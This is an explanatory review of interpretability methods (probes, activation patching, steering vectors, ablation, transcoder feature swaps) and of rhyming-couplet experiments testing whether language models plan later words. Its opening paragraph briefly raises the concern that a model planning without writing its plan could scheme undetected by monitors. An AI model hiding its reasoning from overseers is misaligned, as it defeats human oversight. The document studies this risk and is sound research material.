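# Do language models use the future outputs that can be decoded from their activations? Intervention tests on planned content

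## What are planned outputs, probes and interventions?

A language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Much of what people ask it to write needs a later word to fit an earlier one, as in a rhyming couplet. A simple classifier given only the numbers inside the network can often predict that later word several tokens before the model writes it. This doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier picks up, so researchers test that by changing the information inside the network and checking whether the output changes to match. The results matter for judging how well people can oversee these systems by reading what they write. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting its monitors.

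Planned content means information about an output that the model has not yet produced. The term does not imply that the model uses this information.

### A couplet inside the network

Ma and Rui (2026) use rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?*. They give a model the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and expect a second line such as "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Here "night" is the eighth word of its line, and it has to rhyme with "fright", which came before that line began.

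The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at layer ℓ and token position i is called an activation, or hidden state, and is written h(ℓ, i). Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each activation. After processing the first line, the model has an activation for every token at every layer.

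Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention heads copy information to each position only from that position and earlier ones. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and later layers take it as input. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model picks one token (under "greedy" decoding, the most probable), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

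When the model processes the line break after "fright", no word of the second line exists, so anything about "night" in the activation there is planned content. But the model may be able to rhyme without planned content, because its attention heads can read the sound directly from "fright" when it is about to write the eighth word. The rhyme could be present at "fright" itself, since that word fixes the sound. It could be present at the line break, if some head has carried it there. Or it could appear only late in the second line, perhaps at "the", one step before the model needs it. A planning site is a layer and position where replacing the activation redirects the later output.

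Ma and Rui number positions from the line break, and the numbering depends on how a model family cuts up the text:

| Model family | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Llama-3 | of | fright | comma and line break | and |
| Gemma-3 | fright | comma | line break | and |

In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the comma and the line break are a single token, so position −1 holds the rhyme word. In Gemma-3, where they are separate tokens, position −1 holds the comma.

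In forward planning, an early representation causes the model to produce a specific later word or concept, here "night". In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that "dawn would end the" leads up to "night". Hanna and Ameisen call it planning only when both occur. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *What's the Plan?* and treat the two as stages of one process.

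### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. The usual kind is linear:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is a single activation, such as the one at the line break in layer 30. W is a table of weights with one row for each candidate word, and b is a list of offsets, so Wh + b gives each candidate a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct word), averaged over the training examples.

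To get those examples, Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets. They then removed the second lines and had the model under study write its own, so the "correct word" is whatever that model wrote, whether or not it rhymed well. They trained separate probes for different layers and positions. A readout is the result from one such probe, identified by its model, layer, position and predicted target.

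A probe over Gemma-3-27B's full vocabulary of 262,208 tokens has about 1.4 billion weights, and Ma and Rui had 1,000 couplets to train it on. A probe with that many weights can memorise its training examples, so the relevant measure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples not used in training. Ma and Rui kept back 200 couplets to measure it.

A probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline, the score a simpler method gets without the activation. A unigram baseline guesses from word frequencies alone. Ma and Rui compared this baseline with probes that predicted the token one or more steps ahead in ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. The probes' accuracy fell with distance, and at eight steps they did no better than the baseline. Content is decodable when a probe predicts it better than a stated baseline on held-out examples.

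For couplets, word frequency is a rather weak baseline. Someone who sees only the word "fright" will guess "night" or "light" fairly often, so a probe at the line break might do well just by recovering "fright". Beating a baseline that predicts from "fright" alone would rule this out, but high accuracy still wouldn't show whether later computation uses the information.

### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic attempt to decode later tokens from one activation. It used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model should write "New York City". The activation at "in" must contain some information about "New", which comes next. Pal and colleagues studied how much information it also contains about "York" and "City".

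Pal and colleagues compared four ways to decode the later tokens from the activation. One linear model mapped the activation directly to scores over the vocabulary. Another predicted the last layer's activation at a later position, which GPT-J's own output step then converted into a token. The other two methods copied the activation into the same layer at the last token of a different prompt and let GPT-J continue from there. One used an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The other replaced the prompt's wording with ten vectors trained to make the continuation match the original one.

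They trained the linear models on 100,000 tokens and the learned prompts on 10,000, and tested everything on another 1,000. The best accuracies, in per cent, were these:

| Method | Two tokens ahead | Three ahead | Four ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to vocabulary | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear, to later activation | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant, fixed prompt | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant, learned prompt | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

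A bigram model, which predicts from the frequencies of adjacent tokens, was 20.1% accurate two tokens ahead. The learned prompt was most accurate on activations from the middle layers, whereas the immediately following token was easiest to read at the last layer. Two tokens ahead, the learned prompt's accuracy rose from 26% when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30% to 95% when that confidence was above 90%.

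Accuracy unexpectedly rises with distance in the fixed-prompt row, probably because Pal and colleagues supplied the patched run with the correct intermediate tokens when scoring later ones. A model given "New York" needs little information from a transplanted activation to predict "City". The linear models did not receive these tokens, and their accuracy falls with distance, as expected if the signal fades. I would therefore not treat the 48% as a measure of what one activation contains. The linear rows are cleaner evidence, though their results are modest.

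The result is also limited because the test positions were all places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours easy text, and because the decoding stopped at four tokens, half the distance from the line break to "night".

### Reading a state and changing a state

Pal and colleagues call their transplants causal interventions, and a transplant does change a network's activations, but it changes them in a prompt that has nothing to do with New York. If the model then outputs "York", the transplanted activation held enough information for the later layers to produce it. This does not show whether the model uses that information in the original sentence, where it can look back at "Madison Square Garden" when it needs the next word. Hanna and Ameisen accordingly count *Future Lens* among the observational studies and note that Pal and colleagues did not call their finding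 planning.

To test what can be decoded from the activation at the couplet's line break, a researcher would copy it into a neutral prompt and see whether "night" or its rhymes appear. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher changes the activation within the couplet, leaves the word "fright" in place, and checks whether the second line still ends in "night".

Pal and colleagues' notation covers both cases. Run the model G on a prompt x, put a chosen vector a in place of one activation, and let the rest of the computation go on as usual:

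G(x ‖ h(ℓ, i) := a)

### Activation patching

In activation patching, the vector a comes from a second run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in the one respect under test, runs the model on the source prompt and saves its activations. The model then runs on the destination prompt while the saved vector overwrites the activation at the chosen place:

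h(ℓ, i) ← h′(ℓ, i)

Ma and Rui pair "She felt a sudden sense of fright," with the same line ending in "fear". Only the last word differs, so the patch carries over little except the new word and its sound. In one run with the patch at the rhyme word, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", although its prompt still contained "fright".

They repeat this layer by layer, drawing 20 completions for each of five prompt pairs. The target rate is the share of completions that match the inserted content, which here means rhyming with "fear". Because any large disturbance may disrupt a poem, Ma and Rui compare this rate with the results of two control interventions, which insert either a vector of zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds. A readout passes a causal test if changing the decoded content where the probe found it makes the output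 match the inserted content more often than such controls do.

A failed patch is harder to interpret. Suppose a head in layer 30 copies the rhyme from "fright" to the line break. A patch at the line break in layer 10 comes too early, because the head adds the old rhyme later. This is one reason to sweep over all layers.

Redundancy also makes patching results harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that restore a behaviour, which test whether an activation is sufficient, from patches that break it, which test whether the activation is necessary. Breaking one source at a time has no effect if the model can take its rhyme from either of two places, even though both matter, and restoring one at a time has no effect if it needs both together. The "fear" patch removes one rhyme and supplies another at once, so a high target rate shows that the patched activation was enough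 to redirect the line, while a low rate may mean that the model had a second source for its rhyme.

### Path patching

Patching an activation affects everything downstream that reads it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) contrasts this with patching a single edge of the network's computation, which changes the value for one reader only. Path patching extends the idea to whole routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the running sum:

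G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each route to the output. Give every occurrence its own name and the routes come apart:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Setting x₃ to a different input while the others keep the original value changes only the route that runs through both layers.

For the couplet, Ma and Rui want to know which heads carry the rhyme from "fright" to the line break. They first run the "fright" prompt with the activation at that word replaced by the one from "fear", and save what each candidate head a then writes at the line break:

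a* = a(x ‖ h(fright) := h(fear))

Next they run the unmodified prompt and insert only those saved head outputs at the line break, which is written G(x ‖ a := a*). This second run keeps the word "fright", so any change of rhyme must have come through the chosen heads. The method goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which held the other attention heads at their original values so that no effect could pass through them.

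### Steering vectors

A patch imports everything the donor line contains, its topic and mood included. A steering vector averages much of that away. Take many lines that end in "-ight" words and many that end in "-ear" words, record the activation at the same layer and position in each, and subtract the averages:

v = mean h("-ear" lines) − mean h("-ight" lines)

While the model works on a new "-ight" line, add a multiple of v to its activation:

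h(ℓ, i) ← h(ℓ, i) + αv

Ma and Rui estimate each average from 100 prompts, and Maar and colleagues from 85 lines per rhyme family. Both use α = 1.5. Maar and colleagues report that α = 1 often works but a somewhat larger value gives steadier effects. They suspect the larger value makes up for imprecision in the estimate. They add the vector at only one token, such as the rhyme word or the line break. In one example, Gemma2 9B continues a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the wording changes well before the final word.

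Steering adds a vector to the original activation, whereas patching replaces the activation. Information about the original rhyme therefore remains available to later layers, and the added vector has to outweigh it. A suitable control is to add a random vector of the same length.

### Ablation

Ablation removes something and inserts no alternative. The crudest version sets the activation to zero, h := 0. Heimersheim and Nanda object that zero has no special meaning to the network, and prefer the average over a dataset, h := mean h(x′). Resample ablation instead inserts the activation from some other input and averages over many such inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that these last two differ. Mean ablation measures the effect of one average activation, and resample ablation measures the average of many separate effects. To remove a single direction u, a vector of length one, subtract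 the part of the activation that lies along it:

h ← h − (h · u)u

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the inputs, so what they remove depends on the dataset. For example, replacing the line-break activation with its mean over couplets that all rhyme on "-ight" preserves the information about the rhyme. Using the mean over couplets with many different rhymes removes most of that information, but preserves the information that a line of verse has just ended.

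Ablation inserts no new rhyme, so it has no target rate. The researcher can only count how often "night" and its rhymes disappear, and they may disappear because the whole line has become incoherent.

### Swapping transcoder features

The most selective of these interventions works on units that people can label. An MLP's own units tend to respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate one MLP through a much larger set of units, most of them at zero on any given input. From the MLP's input h it computes feature activations z, and from these an approximation of the MLP's output:

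z = f(Eh + e)

output ≈ Dz + d

E, D, e and d are learned, and f is a simple function. In the transcoders Hanna and Ameisen use, f sets negative values to zero, and each transcoder has 163,840 features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. A rhyme such as "-ayed" may be spread over several features, some for the vowel and others for the final consonant.

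To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen edit z at the end of the first line. In the running example they would multiply the active "-ight" features by −3, take the "-ear" features from another couplet and insert them at 7 times their activation there. With z′ for the edited list, they compute

Δ = D(z′ − z)

and add Δ to the real MLP's output. Because only the difference goes in, whatever the transcoder fails to capture about the MLP stays untouched.

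Hanna and Ameisen found the factors −3 and 7 by manual search, and both make for strong interventions. Feature activations that are normally zero or higher become negative when multiplied by −3, which puts the network in states it would not reach by itself. Multiplying randomly chosen features by similar factors controls for this, and Hanna and Ameisen ran a control of this kind in their experiments on the choice between "a" and "an".

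## Why does a good probe not show that its target is used?

A probe's accuracy depends on how activations and outputs vary together across examples. Training a probe doesn't involve the model's later layers, but whether the model uses an activation depends on what those layers do with it. Two networks could have the same activations at the probed layer on every input, give every probe the same score, and still rely on different activations to produce their output.

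### A copy that nothing reads

A toy network shows how this can happen. Let the rhyme be a single number, +1 for "-ight" and −1 for "-ear". The network stores it at the last word of the first line as a, and an attention head copies it to the line break as b, so b = a. When the rhyme is due, the output step computes a score

s = w_a · a + w_b · b

and writes "night" if s is positive or "appear" if s is negative.

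Suppose w_a = 1 and w_b = 0. A probe on b is 100% accurate, because b equals a in every example. Changing b from +1 to −1 leaves s at 1, and the network still writes "night", but changing a in the same way makes s negative, and the network writes "appear".

Other weights leave the probes' scores as they were but alter what the interventions do. Each row below starts from a = b = +1, and each intervention comes after the copying:

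| w_a, w_b | Probe on a or b | s after a := −1 | s after b := −1 | s after b := 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 100% | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 100% | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 100% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the last row the network uses b, since changing it lowers the score from 1 to 0.2. But the score stays positive and the written word stays the same, so a target rate based only on written words would be zero. The timing of a patch also matters. With weights 0 and 1, the output step never reads a, but changing a before the head copies it would also change b, and therefore the rhyme. The line break in a real couplet could be wired in any of these ways, and no probe there can tell them apart.

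### Probes that recover the input or learn the task

Sometimes a probe can predict the target because the target follows from the input. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The probe needs only an activation that holds the current number, and the model needs no plan, because each number follows from the one before it. Couplets are partly predictable in the same way, since a probe that recovers "fright" only has to supply a list of rhymes.

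Probes with hidden layers can supply a good deal more than that. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe contributes by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to that word wherever it occurred. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined

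selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, which the probe had to memorise. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy on the real tags fell only to 97.2%.

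A comparable control for couplets would assign each first-line ending a fixed arbitrary word, such as "table" for "fright", and train the same probe on those pairs. If the probe learned these pairs as well as the real rhymes, its score on the rhymes would show little more than that the activation identifies the first-line ending.

However, low selectivity does not always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Each random label depends on the word's identity, which activations do record, so a high control score may reflect how clearly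 they record it. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but 5.4 points less selective, and they suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

Newer studies design control labels to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing). The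 real probes beat the shuffled controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone did not explain their scores.

Controls like these test whether the information is in the activation or in the probe, not whether the model uses it. In the toy network with weights 1 and 0, a two-parameter probe on b would pass any of these controls, even though b has weight 0.

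### Why training leaves readable information behind

The best argument for inferring use from decodability is that training adjusts a network only to improve its predictions. It would therefore be odd to find information about "night" at the line break, where the next word is "and", unless a later step used it.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why activations at one position contain information that is useful at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help at a later position, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later.

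To separate them, Wu and colleagues split up the training signal. Treat the weights as if each position i had its own copy θ_i, and let ℓ_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The gradient that training follows is then

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at position i to help later predictions, which is possible because later positions attend to earlier ones. "Myopic" training deletes the j > i terms. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but it isn't trained to compute information at those positions for later use. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

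The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x_n and a coin flip, which determines whether it must output x_n or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network can solve this efficiently by computing sin(10x_n) at position n, before it is needed, and adding up ten such values later. When the sum was required 30% of the time, an ordinary network reached a loss of 0.0030 and a myopic one 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probes found sin(10x_n) in the ordinary network after its first layer. These results show that transformers learn to pre-cache when the task requires it.

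Ordinary text seemed to require much less preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The cross-entropy loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a model with no access to earlier positions. Access to earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93, or 94% as much, with myopic training. Another model took its past activations from the frozen ordinary model, so its own activations did not have to serve later tokens. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens evidently did very little to worsen the ordinary model's next-token predictions.

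The gap widened with model size in the Pythia family, which Wu and colleagues tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) cites this as evidence that pre-caching increases with scale. But all the Pythia runs, including the myopic ones, started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the size of the gap is hard to compare with GPT-2's.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, called circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps at some positions, the weights will compute it at others too, including positions where it is never used. In a model trained on the board game Othello, the researchers could decode the state of squares that had no bearing on the legal next moves. The part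 of the training signal that came from predicting the next move had no measurable role in producing these features. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, and sharing seems to have contributed more.

Their results on text are mixed. Small models trained on children's stories had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it, a much larger gap than in GPT-2, so pre-caching can matter for text as well. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared two properties of each feature: how much removing it affected later predictions relative to the next one, and how heavily a linear probe for tokens further ahead relied on it. The two were negatively correlated, meaning the probe relied more on features that mainly affected the next prediction, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts.

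All three explanations concern why a feature exists, and a breadcrumb can still be used later. The myopic GPT-2, for example, got nearly all of its benefit from context by attending to activations that its training had not prepared for that purpose. But circuit sharing weakens the argument from training, because it explains why a network might hold information at a place where it doesn't use it.

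### Tests by removal

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. They removed the property and checked whether the model got worse at its task. The idea is similar to ordinary ablation, and the removal procedure came from earlier work by Ravfogel and others. They applied it to BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides.

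Deleting one probe's direction may leave the property elsewhere in the activation, where another probe can find it. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier, projected the activations onto the space where its weights have no effect (WPh = 0, where W is the weights, P the projection and h the activation), and repeated both steps on what was left. They stopped when a new classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions. As another, they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output step. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the original drop in accuracy.

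BERT's word accuracy before any removal was about 94%. Afterwards, in per cent:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

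Probes could find the starts of phrases from BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated (0.085) with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, although six properties are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

The phrase result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these runs. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing phrase starts lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions, so BERT may have made some small use of the information. They also warn that their procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, and may remove correlated features as well. Later layers could also partly rebuild the missing information. After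 the team removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points lower.

### Brackets

In natural text, nobody knows for certain which variables a model needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this problem in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by training small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each and activations of up to 64 dimensions.

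Probes on the final layer recovered the nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 and the distance between brackets in the nesting tree with a correlation of 0.35. The distance readout is weak. Its squared error was larger than that of always guessing the mean. Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions the distance probe relied on, and compared this with removing random directions. The changes in accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart, in percentage points, were:

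| Directions removed (of 64) | Found by the probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −30.1 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| 16 | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| 32 | −45.8 | −75.1 |

Removing up to eight of the directions the probe had found barely affected the model, whereas random directions overlapped with something the model depended on. Removing the depth direction had no effect in networks trained on harder versions of the task. By contrast, blocking the single attention link from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered performance by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

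This is good evidence about the network's last step, but not about the whole network. The probes read the final layer, after the attention head had found the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight probe-aligned directions from the vectors that determine where the head attends, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.778 from a level close to 1. So the network does seem to use these directions, one step earlier than the step the main ablation tests targeted.

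Sharma and colleagues' check on bracket type gives another reason for caution. A probe on the final layer identified the type of the open bracket with 100% accuracy, and removing the direction it used did far less damage than blocking the attention link. They take this to mean that the model uses the type in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the output step uses only the final activation, so that activation must still have contained the type in some other direction after the removal.

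They repeated the study on simple sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. In three of four training runs, blocking one attention link from the verb to the subject cut accuracy to chance. The network from the fourth run used this link in both layers and failed only when they blocked it in both.

### Counting objects

A model can also use information that a probe decodes poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and gives its answer from an extra summary token.

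In one counting experiment, a model processed an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy with B erased. Patching the activation at object A from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2 in the middle layers, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. This is surprising because A is in both images. Linear probes on object tokens in those layers recovered the count poorly. In the last layers, the probes recovered it with more than 90% accuracy, but patching the object tokens no longer changed the answer.

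Similarly, probes could decode the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the token in the middle layers, so a patch made there is soon out of date.

The patterns held across 20 pairs of images, all tested on one trained network. With larger counts, patching object tokens often moved the answer towards the donor image's count without reaching it. For example, a three-object donor raised the answer from 1 to 2. The middle-layer tokens may carry a partial signal that affects the count without specifying it, which would explain why probes did badly on them. A study that intervened only where its probes scored well would have missed these tokens.

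### What a causal test has to show

Inserting content tests whether an activation is sufficient to change the output, and removing content tests whether the activation is necessary. In the toy network with weights 0.6 and 0.4, changing a to −1 is sufficient to change the rhyme. But a is not necessary, because setting it to zero leaves s at 0.4 and the network still writes "night". The fourth agreement network had the same kind of backup. So when removing content has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

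A readout passes a causal test only if the target rate under the intervention exceeds the rate under the control by more than sampling error would explain. The intervention and control must be about equally large, and both must act where the probe found the content. If the intervention removes a subspace, which can only show damage, the control must remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, as Elazar and colleagues did.

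The target rate is harder to raise by accident, because random damage easily spoils a rhyme but seldom produces one particular new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen saw this difference in their experiments on "a" and "an", where zeroing random features sometimes lowered a model's accuracy but amplifying random features did not raise it.

Patching a whole activation also changes content that the probe never measured, as with the object tokens in the middle layers. Steering along the probe's direction is more specific, but it can fail because a probe finds whichever direction best separates its training examples, and later layers may use a different one that merely correlates with it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested this kind of steering on six Pythia models at eight stages of training. Probes decoded the target almost perfectly from step 1,000 onwards (AUROC of at least 0.99), yet in 43 of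 the 48 combinations of model and stage, adding the probe's direction to the activation had no clearer effect than adding random ones. The paper is a single-author preprint, and part of its result is unsurprising because the largest model's own answers were close to chance early in training, so there was little behaviour to steer.

A clear pass on an intervention test can mislead if the patch is applied just before the output, because it may then change only the next word and no earlier decision. A clear failure may come from an intervention that puts the network into a state it would never reach on its own.

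Forward and backward planning also need separate tests. Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later, which would be forward planning. But "is" comes next whatever the capital is, so the representation need not have shaped the word in between, as backward planning requires. Similarly, a patch at the line break that replaces "night" with "appear" does not show whether "dawn would end the" depended on the rhyme. To find out, a researcher has to check whether the words before the rhyme change to suit the new rhyme word.

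## If a planned rhyme is changed, does the poem follow?

Most work on planned rhymes goes back to a couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

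Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to its ending. Only at "starving" would features for the sound of "grab it" combine with features for the line's meaning to make "rabbit" the most probable word.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

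Lindsey and colleagues found these features with a cross-layer transcoder. It had 30 million features, each of which reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they used the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features and whose links estimate how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. The graph keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed and includes error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, they used it to form hypotheses, which they tested by intervening in the model itself.

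Tracing the graph backwards from the output "rabbit" led to the line break. Features at the word "it" activated features for the "eet/it/et" sounds, and these activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then strengthened features at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues intervened at the line break. To suppress a group of features, they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line in "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

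The researchers also inserted a word that doesn't rhyme. In a separate poem, they had found a feature that responds to "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added the "green" feature, at one token at a time. The probability of "green" as the ending rose only when they intervened at the line break, although the interventions at other tokens were equally strong. This rules out the possibility that the "green" feature makes the model write "green" wherever it is added. The suppression half of the test is less informative, because the "rabbit" features were active only at the line break and there was nothing to suppress elsewhere.

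Changing the planned rhyme also changed the rest of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote a transition that suited "habit". They then had the model write the whole second line 500 times for each intervention, and its sentence structure changed to lead up to the new ending. They therefore had evidence of both forward and backward planning in this couplet.

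### Twenty-five poems

In a larger test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Maar and colleagues overlook this test when they object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a single closed model. They are right about the single closed model, since nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

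For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the unmodified model ended the next line with "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it ended on "a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme that the prompt called for, even though "light" was still available to later layers.

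The 70% figure is imprecise. Seventy per cent of 25 is not a whole number, so the count was probably 35 out of 50 combinations of poem and word. If so, sampling error alone gives a range of about 56% to 81%. The scoring may also have been loose, because one of the "rabbit" lines that Lindsey and colleagues show as a success ends in "a timid hare". That line suggests the injected feature may represent something closer to the idea of a rabbit than to the word.

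The 70% measures how often the model follows a word that a researcher puts at the line break, not how often the model puts one there itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan. They also say that their graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased sample of successes. The injection test is therefore stronger evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use a planned word than that it usually does so.

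### Twenty-three open models

Maar and colleagues replaced the transcoder with steering vectors, which take far less compute and so let them test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They tested each model both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and after instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests. The exception was Qwen3 32B, whose base version is not public.

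The experiment used 10 rhyme families, such as "-ight", "-ing" and "-oat", and 20 ordered pairs of them, with each family as the starting rhyme in two pairs and the target in two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, of which 85 were used to compute the steering vectors and 20 for testing. Each model wrote 50 second lines for each test line in every condition. This gave 1,000 couplets per condition, for a total of 10,000 unsteered and 20,000 steered couplets per model.

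The two rates to compare are these:

unsteered rate = share of second lines that rhyme with the first line

steered rate = share of second lines that rhyme with the target family instead

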